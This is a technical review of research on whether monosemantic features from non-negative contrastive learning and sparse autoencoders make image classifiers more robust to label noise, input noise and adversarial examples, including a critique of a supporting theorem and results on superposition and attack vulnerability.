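In the other tests, the probes learned from clean photographs with correct labels, and only the test images were altered. Strong Gaussian noise (a standard deviation of 0.6) on every pixel reduced accuracy on ImageNet-100 to 28.9% with ordinary features, 30.7% with the SAE and 33.3% with NCL. Uniform noise of the same nominal strength lowered accuracy much less, and the three results were within 1.2 points of one another.

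Zhang and colleagues also tested three natural or semi-natural shifts, using sketches, a standard collection of corruptions, and stylised images, which keep an object's shape but give it the texture of a painting. NCL improved on ordinary features by 1.7 to 2.2 points. The original NCL paper had already reported these three tests on features taken before the projector, and the table shows both sets of results.

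| Features | Sketches | Stylised | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, after the projector | 23.5 | 16.5 | 31.7 |
| SAE, after the projector | 24.4 | 17.2 | 32.5 |
| NCL, after the projector | 25.2 | 18.7 | 33.6 |
| Ordinary, before the projector | 27.1 | 19.6 | 34.5 |
| NCL, before the projector | 28.0 | 21.2 | 36.1 |

Ordinary features from before the projector do better than the monosemantic features from after it on all three. Someone who wants a classifier that works well on sketches would gain more by discarding the projector, which is standard practice, than by making its output monosemantic. NCL pretraining still adds 0.9 to 1.6 points before the projector, where nothing forces the features to be monosemantic, so NCL may simply be a slightly better way to pretrain the network.

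Differences of this size are also hard to interpret across studies. On clean ImageNet-100 images, with features taken after the projector, NCL scored 68.9% in the original paper and 66.8% in the later one, while ordinary features scored 66.8% in both. Training details can evidently change the result by about two points, which is as much as NCL gains on the natural shifts. Other researchers found that reducing class selectivity improved accuracy on corrupted images.

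Ordinary features, however, withstand the random removal of neurons better. Wang and colleagues kept a random quarter of the 2,048 neurons in the NCL experiments and retrained the probe. Accuracy with ordinary features barely changed, from 66.8% to 66.2%, while NCL's fell from 68.9% to 64.3%. If each concept is spread over many neurons, any large sample of them will retain most of the information, whereas a concept with its own neuron is lost when that neuron is removed. Giving concepts their own neurons is an advantage when one can choose which neurons to keep. When Wang and colleagues kept the 512 that were most active on average, NCL lost no accuracy.

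### Fine-tuning the whole network

A linear probe leaves the pretrained network fixed. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole network on ImageNet-100, in two ways. In ordinary fine-tuning, the score for class c is f(x)·w_c, where f(x) is the network's features and w_c is the weights for that class, and training minimises cross-entropy loss. Non-negative fine-tuning applies a ReLU to the features, so the score is ReLU(f(x))·w_c.

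The benefit was largest when labelled data were scarce. With 10% of the training images, ordinary fine-tuning reached 49.2% accuracy on new images and non-negative fine-tuning reached 52.9%. With 20% of the images the figures were 60.8% and 62.8%, and with all of them 75.6% and 76.1%. With 10% of the data, the non-negative network was less accurate on the training images themselves, at 83.6% compared with 88.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. It fitted its few examples less closely and generalised better from them, as a successful regulariser does (a restriction that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely).

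Wrong labels produced a larger gap between ordinary and non-negative fine-tuning. Non-negative fine-tuning raised accuracy from 32.7% to 46.2% at 80% label noise, and from 15.3% to 28.3% at 90%. At 90% noise, a linear probe on the ordinary features of a frozen network did better than both, with 34.5%. When almost all labels are wrong, freezing the network helps more than making its features non-negative. At 30% noise, however, non-negative fine-tuning (69.6%) beat the best probe (63.8%).

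An earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that changes other than the ReLU would also help. They trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100 from scratch, with correct labels, and raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.6% by making both the features and the class weights non-negative. Adding a projector without this constraint raised it to 78.4%, and the two changes together raised it to 79.2%.

### How monosemantic are these features?

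To confirm that their methods worked, Zhang and colleagues measured the features' semantic consistency. On ImageNet-100, it averaged 1.0% for ordinary features, 7.2% for the SAE and 12.3% for NCL. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 1.0%, 3.1% and 8.2%. Non-negative fine-tuning with a fifth of the ImageNet-100 data raised consistency from 2.1% to 18.4%.

Even with NCL, about seven in eight of the images that activate a typical neuron come from outside its main class. Some of these neurons may still respond to a single concept that many classes share, such as fur. The experiments compare two sets of features that are both far from one class per neuron, with one set somewhat closer than the other.

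The 1.0% score for ordinary contrastive features is uninformative because those features are almost never exactly zero. Practically every image therefore counts as activating every neuron, and with 100 equally common classes the score has to be 1%.

At the other extreme, a neuron can score well just by firing rarely. One that fires on ten images scores at least 10%, whatever they show, because the most common class must include at least one of the ten. Cui, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning*, studied NCL features on CIFAR-100 and found that the rank correlation across neurons between how often a neuron fires and its semantic consistency stayed between −0.86 and −0.92 throughout training. Much of the rise in consistency could therefore reflect greater sparsity, which a ReLU or a keep-the-largest-256 rule produces directly.

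The advantage was larger where consistency was higher, which favours monosemanticity over plain sparsity as the explanation. With the same settings on both datasets, the SAE had higher consistency on ImageNet-100 (7.2% against 3.1%) and a larger advantage at 90% label noise (11.2 points against 2.6). NCL had the highest consistency and the largest advantage on each dataset. But these are only four comparisons, and the datasets differ in many other ways, including image size and detail.

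### Regularisation as a rival explanation

The SAE result most clearly needs another explanation. The SAE computes its units from the ordinary features, so it adds no information about an image. It must therefore help by making wrong labels harder to fit, which it could do by separating concepts or simply by discarding information.

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of SAE units that stay active, with these results on ImageNet-100.

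| Active units | No noise | 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2 | 59.3 | 58.3 | 45.9 |
| 256 | 66.1 | 60.6 | 58.6 | 45.7 |
| 512 | 66.4 | 60.4 | 55.7 | 43.1 |
| 1,024 | 66.8 | 60.4 | 55.2 | 38.9 |
| No SAE | 66.8 | 60.1 | 54.9 | 34.5 |

With fewer active units, accuracy falls on clean labels and rises under heavy noise, as expected from stronger regularisation. At 30% noise, keeping only 64 units already gives lower accuracy than using no SAE. The paper does not report semantic consistency for each setting, so we cannot tell from the table whether robustness tracks consistency or just the number of active units.

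The projector provides stronger evidence that something other than monosemanticity matters. An appendix compares probes on features from either side of it.

| Features | No noise | 30% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before the projector | 68.6 | 49.3 | 9.7 |
| NCL, before the projector | 69.5 | 50.6 | 9.8 |
| Ordinary, after the projector | 66.8 | 60.1 | 34.4 |
| NCL, after the projector | 66.7 | 63.9 | 48.1 |

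Zhang and colleagues read this as support for their claim, because NCL guarantees monosemantic features only after the projector, and it helps with label noise only there. That is a fair point, and it rules out the idea that NCL just produces a better ResNet-18 for noisy labels. But the ordinary projector, whose output has the lowest possible semantic consistency, raises accuracy at 90% noise by 24.7 points, and NCL adds another 13.7. So robustness to label noise can improve greatly without any measured gain in monosemanticity. A projector tends to discard details that differ between altered copies of the same photograph, and those details are probably useful for memorising individual images.

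The same table shows that non-negativity is not enough. ResNet-18's own output, before the projector, is non-negative because its last step averages the outputs of a ReLU. Probes on that output did worst.

A probe's training settings could also account for some of the differences. If there is no penalty on the probe's weights, doubling every feature has the same effect as quadrupling the learning rate. Two sets of features that differ only in scale can therefore fit the wrong labels to different degrees in the same 50 passes through the data. One could check this by choosing the weight penalty and stopping point separately for each set of features and comparing the best results. Zhang and colleagues report no such check, and the instructions for their public code list runs for clean labels, wrong labels and noisy images but none that vary these settings.

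Symmetric cross-entropy is a loss function designed to resist wrong labels. On ImageNet-100 with 95% label noise, this loss and the monosemantic features each helped, and using both worked best. This makes it less likely that the features merely duplicate the effect of the loss. But a different restriction on the features might have helped as much as monosemanticity, since the benefits of regularisers often add up.

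Another missing comparison is with features that are sparse but not monosemantic. An experimenter could pass the ordinary features through a random, untrained encoder and keep the 256 largest of its 2,048 outputs. If a probe on these did as well as a probe on the SAE's units, sparsity would be enough without monosemanticity. The closest experiment is in the NCL paper, where Wang and colleagues added a penalty on the absolute size of the features to ordinary contrastive learning on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 87.2%, whereas NCL reached 88.6%. But the penalty left only 0.03% of the features at zero, against 69.65% for NCL, so the penalised features were hardly sparse. The labels were also correct, so the experiment did not test robustness to wrong labels.

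There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that one concept per neuron can itself help a linear probe. Applying the same random rotation to all the NCL features would make every neuron mix many concepts and reduce semantic consistency to about 1%. Yet a probe trained from zero weights by plain gradient descent, with or without a penalty on the squared weights, would make exactly the same predictions as it would without the rotation, at any noise rate. This is because its predictions depend on the features only through the dot products between images' feature vectors, which a rotation preserves.

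Mislabelled cars would therefore do the same damage whether one neuron represented cars or the car direction were spread over every neuron, which undercuts the intuitive argument that a dedicated car neuron contains the damage. Properties that survive rotation could still help, such as different classes lying at right angles to each other. NCL may well encourage that, possibly by the same mechanism that makes its neurons more monosemantic. The rotation argument does not apply to probes that treat each neuron separately, for example through a penalty on absolute weights or an optimiser such as Adam, which sets a different step size for each weight. Rotating the features and retraining the probe would test the argument with little compute.

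### Consistent features and correct predictions

Zhang and colleagues also examined a classifier trained with 90% label noise. For each ImageNet-100 image, they measured the semantic consistency of the neuron with the largest activation. The average was 22.5% for images the classifier got right and 16.3% for those it got wrong. On CIFAR-100 the averages were 14.9% and 9.4%. The class with the highest accuracy was boathouses, and the neuron with the largest weight for that class responded most strongly to boathouses. The class with the lowest accuracy was jeans, and the neuron with the largest weight for that class responded to a mixture of classes.

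Differences in difficulty between the classes could explain this correlation. Photographs of boathouses resemble one another and little else, which makes it easy both to learn a neuron for them and to classify them. Jeans appear on people, in many settings and often alongside other objects in the dataset, which makes both tasks hard. Comparing images within the same class would remove some of this effect. A more convincing test would be to make one class's neurons more or less consistent, hold everything else fixed, and measure accuracy on that class.

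Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem and a toy experiment to explain the effect of label noise, but neither involves the image networks themselves.

### Replications and later work

Cui and colleagues, a separate research group, reproduced the original NCL result on clean labels. With a ResNet-18, NCL raised probe accuracy from 68.3% to 69.6% on ImageNet-100 and from 59.7% to 60.7% on CIFAR-100. The group then tried to make the features more consistent, arguing that NCL handles shared backgrounds badly. If a bird and a plane both appear against blue sky, the loss pushes the "sky" neuron down to separate the two photographs, but pushes it up to match two copies of the bird photograph. Their method, BayesNCL, adds a gate that can switch off each neuron for a given image, and a penalty that discourages the gates from opening too often.

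Semantic consistency on ImageNet-100 rose from 14.9% to 36.1%, a much larger increase than the one between the SAE and NCL in the robustness study, but probe accuracy rose by only 0.8 points, to 70.4%. On CIFAR-100, consistency rose from 9.9% to 22.0% and accuracy stayed at 60.7%. A version of NCL that kept only the most active neurons reached 70.1% accuracy on ImageNet-100, with slightly lower consistency than plain NCL. A version of BayesNCL with a simpler gate had the highest consistency, 40.9%, but its accuracy of 69.6% was no better than NCL's. On clean labels, then, higher consistency made little difference to accuracy.

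These models would allow a better test of whether monosemanticity protects against wrong labels. On ImageNet-100, BayesNCL keeps more neurons active than NCL does, yet its neurons are more consistent, so it partly separates monosemanticity from sparsity. If monosemanticity does protect against wrong labels, BayesNCL should clearly beat both NCL and the version that keeps only the most active neurons when labels are noisy. Cui and colleagues ran their main comparisons with correct labels. They also used Waterbirds, a dataset designed to test whether a bird classifier relies on the background, to check that their features still represented the background (93.4% accuracy, against 93.3% for NCL). This result does not show whether a bird classifier built on those features would ignore the background.

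It is also uncertain how these methods behave in larger networks. When Cui and colleagues switched to ResNet-50, a deeper version of the same design, consistency was only 6.4% for NCL and 13.4% for BayesNCL. Researchers have trained SAEs on CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions, and found that individual units became more monosemantic, but their aim was to interpret and steer the model. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have independently replicated the label-noise result or published a test of it on CLIP or any other large vision model.

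## Does the mathematical explanation for resistance to label noise hold up?

To explain why monosemantic features resist wrong labels, Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about a network with a single neuron. According to the theorem, a polysemantic feature separates two classes better when the labels are clean, but a monosemantic one separates them better once a quarter or more of the labels are wrong. This reversal depends on the units used to measure the features. The polysemantic feature is more accurate at every noise rate below 50%. A more promising explanation is that some features make it harder for a classifier to fit wrong labels, and they can do so without each neuron representing a single concept.

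### The theorem

The theorem concerns two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂. Each is zero with probability 0.2 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The label is 1 if x₁ is larger than x₂, and 0 otherwise. The network has only one neuron for the two inputs. In the monosemantic case, the neuron's value is x₁. In the polysemantic case, it is x₁ − x₂, so the two inputs share the neuron, as the cat and the car did in the toy model.

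Zhang and colleagues compare the two with a score adapted from linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that looks for features whose class averages are far apart relative to the spread within each class. If μ₀ and μ₁ are a feature's averages in the two classes, and σ₀ and σ₁ its standard deviations, the score is

J = |μ₁ − μ₀| / (σ₀σ₁).

With clean labels, x₁ averages 0.21 in one class and 0.61 in the other, while x₁ − x₂ averages −0.36 and 0.39. The gap between the classes is therefore 0.41 for x₁ and 0.75 for x₁ − x₂. The standard deviations are all between 0.24 and 0.28, so x₁ − x₂, with its larger gap, has the higher J (10.16, compared with 6.20 for x₁).

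Label noise then flips each label with probability η. Each noisy class becomes a mixture of the two true classes, which brings the averages closer together and widens the spread. According to the theorem, J falls by a larger proportion for x₁ − x₂ than for x₁, and x₁ has the higher J from η = 25% up to 50%.

Working the case through confirms this. At 25% noise, J is about 2.10 for x₁ and 2.09 for x₁ − x₂, and at 40% it is 0.77 and 0.72. The scores cross at about 24%. (The paper's formula for the noisy variances contains a slip, which makes the weights of the mixture add up to more than one. These figures use the correct weights.)

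### Why the reversal depends on units

Multiplying a feature by a constant c multiplies the gap between the averages by c and σ₀σ₁ by c², so J is divided by c. Doubling x₁ would lower its J at 25% noise from 2.10 to 1.05, and x₁ − x₂ would again have the higher J. But doubling a feature doesn't change the information it carries, and a probe can compensate by halving its weight.

A fairer comparison gives the two features weights of the same length. The weights that produce x₁ are (1, 0), with length 1, and those that produce x₁ − x₂ are (1, −1), with length √2. Dividing x₁ − x₂ by √2 multiplies its J by √2, to 2.96 at 25% noise. Its J is then higher than that of x₁ at every noise rate below 50%.

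The Fisher ratio, (μ₁ − μ₀)²/(σ₀² + σ₁²), is a score that doesn't depend on units, and it is higher for x₁ − x₂ throughout. The table gives both scores, along with the accuracy of the best cut-off on each feature. Only the two J values without noise appear in the paper; the other figures follow from its definitions.

| | No noise | 25% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| J for x₁ | 6.20 | 2.10 | 0.77 |
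| J for x₁ − x₂ | 10.16 | 2.09 | 0.72 |
| J for (x₁ − x₂)/√2 | 14.37 | 2.96 | 1.02 |
| Fisher ratio for x₁ | 1.25 | 0.21 | 0.031 |
| Fisher ratio for x₁ − x₂ | 3.80 | 0.39 | 0.054 |
| Best accuracy with x₁ | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Best accuracy with x₁ − x₂ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The reversal occurs because, as the noise rate approaches 50%, both noisy classes come to resemble the whole population, where x₁ − x₂ has exactly twice the variance of x₁. The two classes then have nearly equal standard deviations, so J is approximately the gap divided by a variance. The gap is 1.84 times as large for x₁ − x₂, but the variance is 2 times as large, so J is slightly higher for x₁. If J instead divided the gap by a standard deviation, which has the same units, it would be 1.84/√2, or 1.30, times as high for x₁ − x₂ as for x₁.

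The theorem is still right that noise reduces J by a larger proportion for the polysemantic feature, x₁ − x₂, because changing units doesn't affect proportions. Noise also reduces the Fisher ratio proportionally more for x₁ − x₂, but the ratio stays higher than the monosemantic feature's. It is about three times as high with clean labels, and this advantage shrinks towards 1.7 times as the noise rate approaches 50%.

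### What happens to accuracy

A classifier's accuracy is a more direct test than either score. Suppose a cut-off on some feature predicts the true label with probability A. Its predictions match the noisy labels with probability η + (1 − 2η)A, which rises with A as long as η is below 50%. The cut-off that best fits unlimited noisy data is therefore also the best one for the true labels.

For x₁ − x₂, the best cut-off is zero, which always gives the right label because the label is defined by the sign of x₁ − x₂. For x₁, the best cut-off is 0.375, which x₂ is equally likely to fall above or below. This cut-off gives the right label 77% of the time at every noise rate below 50%.

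The theorem's explanation doesn't obviously hold up when data are limited either. A probe on one neuron fits one weight and one offset whichever feature it receives, so neither feature gives it more parameters for memorising wrong labels.

The task also matters more here than the number of concepts per neuron. The label depends on both inputs, but the monosemantic neuron represents only one of them. If the label instead recorded whether x₁ exceeded 0.5, x₁ would classify every example correctly and x₁ − x₂ would misclassify some, with or without noise. In the image experiments, by contrast, monosemantic and ordinary features gave nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet-100 with clean labels.

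An appendix proves a similar result for noisy inputs. If independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation λ is added to x₁ and x₂, x₁ has the higher J once λ reaches about 0.55. This is again due to the units, because x₁ − x₂ collects noise from both inputs and so has twice the noise variance. But at λ = 0.55, the cut-offs that are best on clean data give the right label about 67% of the time with x₁ − x₂ and 63% with x₁.

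### A simulation with forty concepts

Zhang and colleagues also ran a larger simulation that avoids the problem with J by measuring accuracy. It has 40 inputs and 20 neurons, and the label is the index of the largest input. They trained linear probes on monosemantic features, which represent 20 of the inputs with one neuron each and omit the rest, and on polysemantic features, which represent more than 20 inputs with overlapping directions.

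| Features | Clean | 90% of training labels wrong | Gaussian noise on test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monosemantic | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Polysemantic | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Here the order does reverse: label noise lowers accuracy by 32 points with polysemantic features and by 19 points with monosemantic ones. This is better evidence for the claim than the theorem is, though Zhang and colleagues give only one figure for each condition and do not state how many examples they trained the probes on.

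The comparison also changes two things at once, because the monosemantic features are unmixed but cover only 20 concepts, half of the total. The largest input is among those 20 half of the time, so any classifier using these features could reach at most about 50% accuracy, which the probe did. The polysemantic features contain some information about more classes, but the probe has to extract it from overlapping signals. Noise might harm that probe more because its task is harder, even if the number of concepts per neuron has no effect of its own.

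Rotating the 20 monosemantic features among themselves would distinguish between these explanations. As with the NCL features, the rotation would not affect a probe trained from zero weights by plain gradient descent, so its accuracy with wrong labels would still be 0.31.

A network also seems unlikely to learn the polysemantic features under the stated conditions. Elhage and colleagues found that superposition requires features that are usually absent, whereas these inputs are present 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe their encoder as linear, and a linear model never gains from superposition. If all inputs matter equally, it can reconstruct two of them through one neuron equally well from x₁, (x₁ − x₂)/√2 or (x₁ + x₂)/√2. Training could produce mixed features by chance, but would not favour them.

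Adding a ReLU to the output, as in the main version of the toy model, would not make sharing a neuron worthwhile at this level of activity. For two equally important inputs, each present 80% of the time, the expected squared error is 0.107 with a dedicated neuron and 0.213 with a shared one. The theorem therefore compares x₁ with a feature that the original model would not learn under the same conditions.

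If each input is zero 80% of the time, superposition is the better way to store them, which removes this objection. But the result still doesn't reverse, because predicting 1 whenever x₁ is above zero is right 98% of the time, while the sign of x₁ − x₂ is always right.

### Bias and variance as a better explanation

The theorem describes whole populations, but the damage in the image experiments must come mostly from limited data. With 100 equally common classes and errors spread evenly among them, noise shrinks the differences between the classes' average labels without changing their order. Given unlimited data, a probe trained on squared error would make exactly the same predictions at any noise rate below 99%. (Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, lacks this exact guarantee, so noise may shift such a probe somewhat even with unlimited data.)

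With limited data, it helps to divide a probe's error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the probe's predictions over many possible training sets, for instance because a restriction prevents the probe from fitting the true pattern. Variance is the error from fitting chance details of one training set, including its wrong labels. Restricting the probe or its features usually raises bias and lowers variance.

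Heavy label noise makes variance far more important. At 30% noise, a cat image is labelled "cat" 70% of the time and any other image is labelled "cat" 0.3% of the time, a difference of about 70 percentage points. At 90% noise, the chances are 10% and 0.9%, a difference of about 9 points. The random variation in the label, relative to the square of that difference, is more than a hundred times as large at 90% noise as at 30%. A restriction that makes little difference at 30% noise can therefore help greatly at 90%, even if it somewhat reduces accuracy on clean data. Zhang and colleagues' SAE results followed this pattern as they kept fewer units active.

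In *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) work out a version of this argument for ordinary contrastive features. They assume that altered copies of images from one subclass, such as apples within fruit, are much more alike than copies from different subclasses. Under that assumption, the features vary strongly along one direction per subclass and only weakly along all others. The correct labels lie mostly along the strong directions, whereas random errors are spread over all directions.

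They then analyse a linear probe trained on squared error with a penalty of strength β on large weights. Along each direction, the probe reproduces a fraction s²/(s² + β) of the pattern in the labels, where the singular value s measures how strongly the features vary along that direction. For example, if β = 0.1 and s² is 1 for 100 of 2,048 directions and 0.01 for the rest, the probe reproduces 91% of the pattern along each strong direction but only 9% along each weak one. It then absorbs about one seventeenth as much of the variance due to label noise as it would if all 2,048 directions were strong.

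Xue and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case with classes of equal size, such a probe recovers the true label of every training example as long as the noise rate is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. The limit is 99% for 100 classes, but it falls to 50% if all the mislabelled examples in some subclass get the same wrong label, as might happen when people confuse lynxes with cats. The result applies to the training images, so it doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on new ones.

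The explanation doesn't require monosemantic neurons, because rotating the features leaves the singular values unchanged. It could therefore explain why the projector helped so much with wrong labels even when its neurons showed no measurable monosemanticity. NCL may add to the effect by making the weak directions even weaker, but Zhang and colleagues do not report singular values for either set of features.

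### When one concept per neuron could matter

Monosemantic neurons could reduce variance in a second way, if each class depends on only a few concepts and the probe favours solutions with few non-zero weights. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) compares features that each represent one underlying factor with reversible linear mixtures of those factors. An unrestricted probe can undo the mixing, so the two sets differ only when the probe is restricted. Limiting the probe to a few features reduces variance in both cases. The limit adds no bias with the separated features, because the true solution uses few of them, but it may add bias with the mixed ones, because the same solution needs many.

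In a simulation where 5% of the factors mattered, Lachapelle and colleagues found that combining separated features with a lasso penalty, which encourages sparsity by penalising absolute weights, generalised best when training examples were very scarce. A ridge penalty, which penalises squared weights, gave no comparable benefit. With enough data, all combinations performed about equally well.

*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for random labels. It considers two classes and d features, only s of which affect the label, with each of n labels drawn at random from its true probability. Any algorithm unaffected by rotating the inputs, such as plain gradient descent on a linear probe (with or without early stopping), has an excess loss of at least order (d − 1)/n. A method that favours sparse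 solutions can achieve order (s log d)/n. For 2,048 features of which 20 matter, the first expression is about 13 times the second, ignoring unspecified constant factors.

The sparse method that Ghosh and colleagues analyse also uses gradient descent, but each weight is a product, wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, and both factors start small. The gradient for uᵢ is proportional to vᵢ and vice versa, so small weights change more slowly than large ones. Weights that the data consistently push in one direction become large, while those that receive only random pushes stay near zero.

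An earlier paper, *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024), tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. A network with ordinary weights and one with product weights both reached 85% accuracy. After the experimenters doubled the number of inputs by adding random pixels, the ordinary network was worse at ignoring them. This result supports the mechanism, but because the noise was in the inputs, it doesn't show that the mechanism protects against wrong labels.

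If Zhang and colleagues trained their probes by plain gradient descent, this second mechanism cannot explain their results, and the first is the better candidate. One experiment could test both mechanisms by comparing probes trained on ordinary features, NCL features and a randomly rotated copy of the NCL features, at several noise rates and training-set sizes. For each set of features, the experimenter would train one probe with a ridge penalty and another with a lasso penalty, tuning each penalty's strength separately on a small set of correctly labelled images.

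The ridge probe should do equally well on the original and rotated NCL features. If the lasso probe does better on the original features, and this advantage grows with label noise and shrinks with more data, then having one concept per neuron itself helps. The experimenter could also test the role of the strong and weak directions by rescaling the ordinary features so that their singular values match those of the NCL features. If this closes most of the gap between ordinary and NCL features under the ridge probe, NCL's advantage comes mainly from how strongly its features vary in different directions.

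## Does packing features together make a model easier to fool?

Packing features together does make small artificial networks easier to fool. Several teams have trained such networks to store more features than there are neurons, and small, well-chosen changes to the input harmed performance more as the features became more crowded. The evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. In one set of vision models, reducing the overlap between class directions fivefold barely improved accuracy under attack.

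An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it, although a person would still classify it correctly. Researchers give the attacker a budget, which limits either the total length of the change or the change to any single pixel. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), finds the direction that raises the model's loss fastest, takes a small step that way, shrinks the change if it exceeds the budget, and repeats.

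### How an attacker exploits interference

In the toy model of superposition, the network reads the first feature using the weights in the first row of WᵀW. Without interference, this row is (1, 0, 0, …). Elhage and colleagues point out that with superposition it looks more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), and each ε gives an attacker another way to change the readout.

Suppose a readout has weight 1 on its own feature and ε = 0.1 on each of k = 100 others. An attacker limited to a change of total length δ does best by changing each feature in proportion to its weight. Ignoring the ReLU, this moves the readout by δ√(1 + 100 × 0.1²), or about 1.41δ. If the attacker can instead change every feature by δ, the readout moves by δ(1 + 100 × 0.1) = 11δ. Without interference, either attack would move the readout by only δ. The two effects are not directly comparable, because the second attack has a total length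 of about 10δ.

Random noise does much less harm. If each feature moves up or down by δ at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the readout typically moves by about 1.41δ rather than 11δ.

The learned offset in each readout has a similar weakness. In this example, three unrelated features at full strength add 0.3 to the readout, and an offset of −0.3 cancels this. The offset works on ordinary inputs, where few features are present at once. But an attacker who raises all 100 features by 0.05 adds 0.5, so the readout stays positive after the offset even though its feature is absent.

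The squared weights in the example add up to 2. When n directions of length 1 are spread evenly over m neurons, this sum equals n/m, the number of features per dimension. An attacker who can make a change of limited total length can then move a readout by up to √(n/m) times that length, so packing in more features per neuron should make a network steadily easier to attack.

This attack doesn't depend on whether individual neurons are monosemantic. Rotating all the feature directions together changes what each neuron responds to, but it leaves WᵀW, and therefore the attack, unchanged. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) prove that two linear classifiers whose feature directions differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. Making neurons monosemantic should help against this kind of attack only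 if it also reduces the overlap between features.

The argument also assumes that the attacker can change features directly. Someone attacking an image classifier can change only pixels, and the earlier layers determine how far a given change in pixels moves each feature. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that an attacker can exploit interference at every layer, so that small errors build up through the network. That is plausible, but the toy calculation doesn't include it.

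### Attacks on toy networks

Elhage and colleagues tested the argument with attacks 10% as long as the average input. With very sparse inputs, most of the ReLUs output zero and the gradient vanishes, so rather than search by gradient, they calculated the best attack on each feature from WᵀW and used the most harmful one. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

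Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment in two ways. They first trained 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 neurons, varying how often each feature was present, from always to one time in ten. Rarer features produced more superposition, and the networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. The comparison is flawed because changing how often features occur also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should, if anything, hide the effect, because fewer active features leave fewer active ReLUs for an attacker to exploit.

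Their second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the data the same and changing the training. In adversarial training, the network learns from both attacked and clean inputs, weighted equally here. The resulting networks were harder to attack and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair that Gorton and Lewis examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

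Two of their results don't fit a simple rule that more superposition means more vulnerability. Adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Vulnerability also dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, as the cat and the car did in the one-neuron example. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are safer than others but leave the dip unexplained.

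Part of the explanation may be that a feature in an opposite pair overlaps with only one other. If the attacker can change every feature by δ, the readout of a paired feature moves by 2δ, compared with 11δ in the earlier example, although both arrangements have about two features per dimension. But Gorton and Lewis limited the attack's total length, and a change of total length δ moves the readout by 1.41δ in both arrangements. The ReLU therefore probably matters too. When only the cat is present, the car's readout is well below zero before the ReLU, so a small change can't lift it above zero.

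Stevinson and colleagues studied classification instead of reconstruction. In their artificial task, each input contains some evidence for each of k classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the input into m numbers and uses them to score the classes. Because the rule is known, the experimenters can check that an attack has changed the network's answer without changing the right one. When m equalled k, the network gave each class a direction at right angles to the others, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

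Attacks succeeded easily when networks had fewer dimensions than classes. In networks with two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. More classes also give an attacker more wrong answers to aim for, but that can't be the main reason for the drop, since a network with five dimensions still had 87.2% accuracy with ten classes. In another test, the researchers forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs.

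The same paper reports that PGD attacks closely matched the best attack calculated from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This match mainly confirms the formula, rather than showing that overlap makes a model easier to fool, because in a linear network an attack that follows the gradient should find the calculated direction whether or not the features overlap.

The experiments on transfer are more informative. An example designed to fool one network can often fool another, and under the interference account this should happen when the two networks have arranged their features similarly. Stevinson and colleagues controlled the arrangement through correlations in the training data. When the inputs were independent, each training run produced a different arrangement, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. With a stronger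 pattern of correlations, the arrangement was nearly the same every time, and 98% transferred.

### Attacks on image classifiers

To test the idea on images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 and other small-image datasets. They inserted a narrow layer just before the final classifier and varied its width. Each class has a direction in this layer, so the overlaps between directions can be measured without an SAE.

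The overlaps did predict the form of the attacks. For example, an attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the class directions. Across successful attacks on CIFAR-10, the average correlation between the predicted and actual effects on the other classes was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The higher figure is partly due to geometry, because with only two dimensions, almost any push from "truck" towards "car" moves the other eight scores in much the same pattern.

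Comparing overlap with accuracy under attack is more useful for understanding why an attack succeeds, since we can't learn that from the attack's form. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, with overlap measured as the average absolute cosine similarity between class directions. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Dimensions | Overlap | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
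|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 15% |

(The paper reports overlap and attack results separately, with clean accuracies that differ by up to 1.1 points.)

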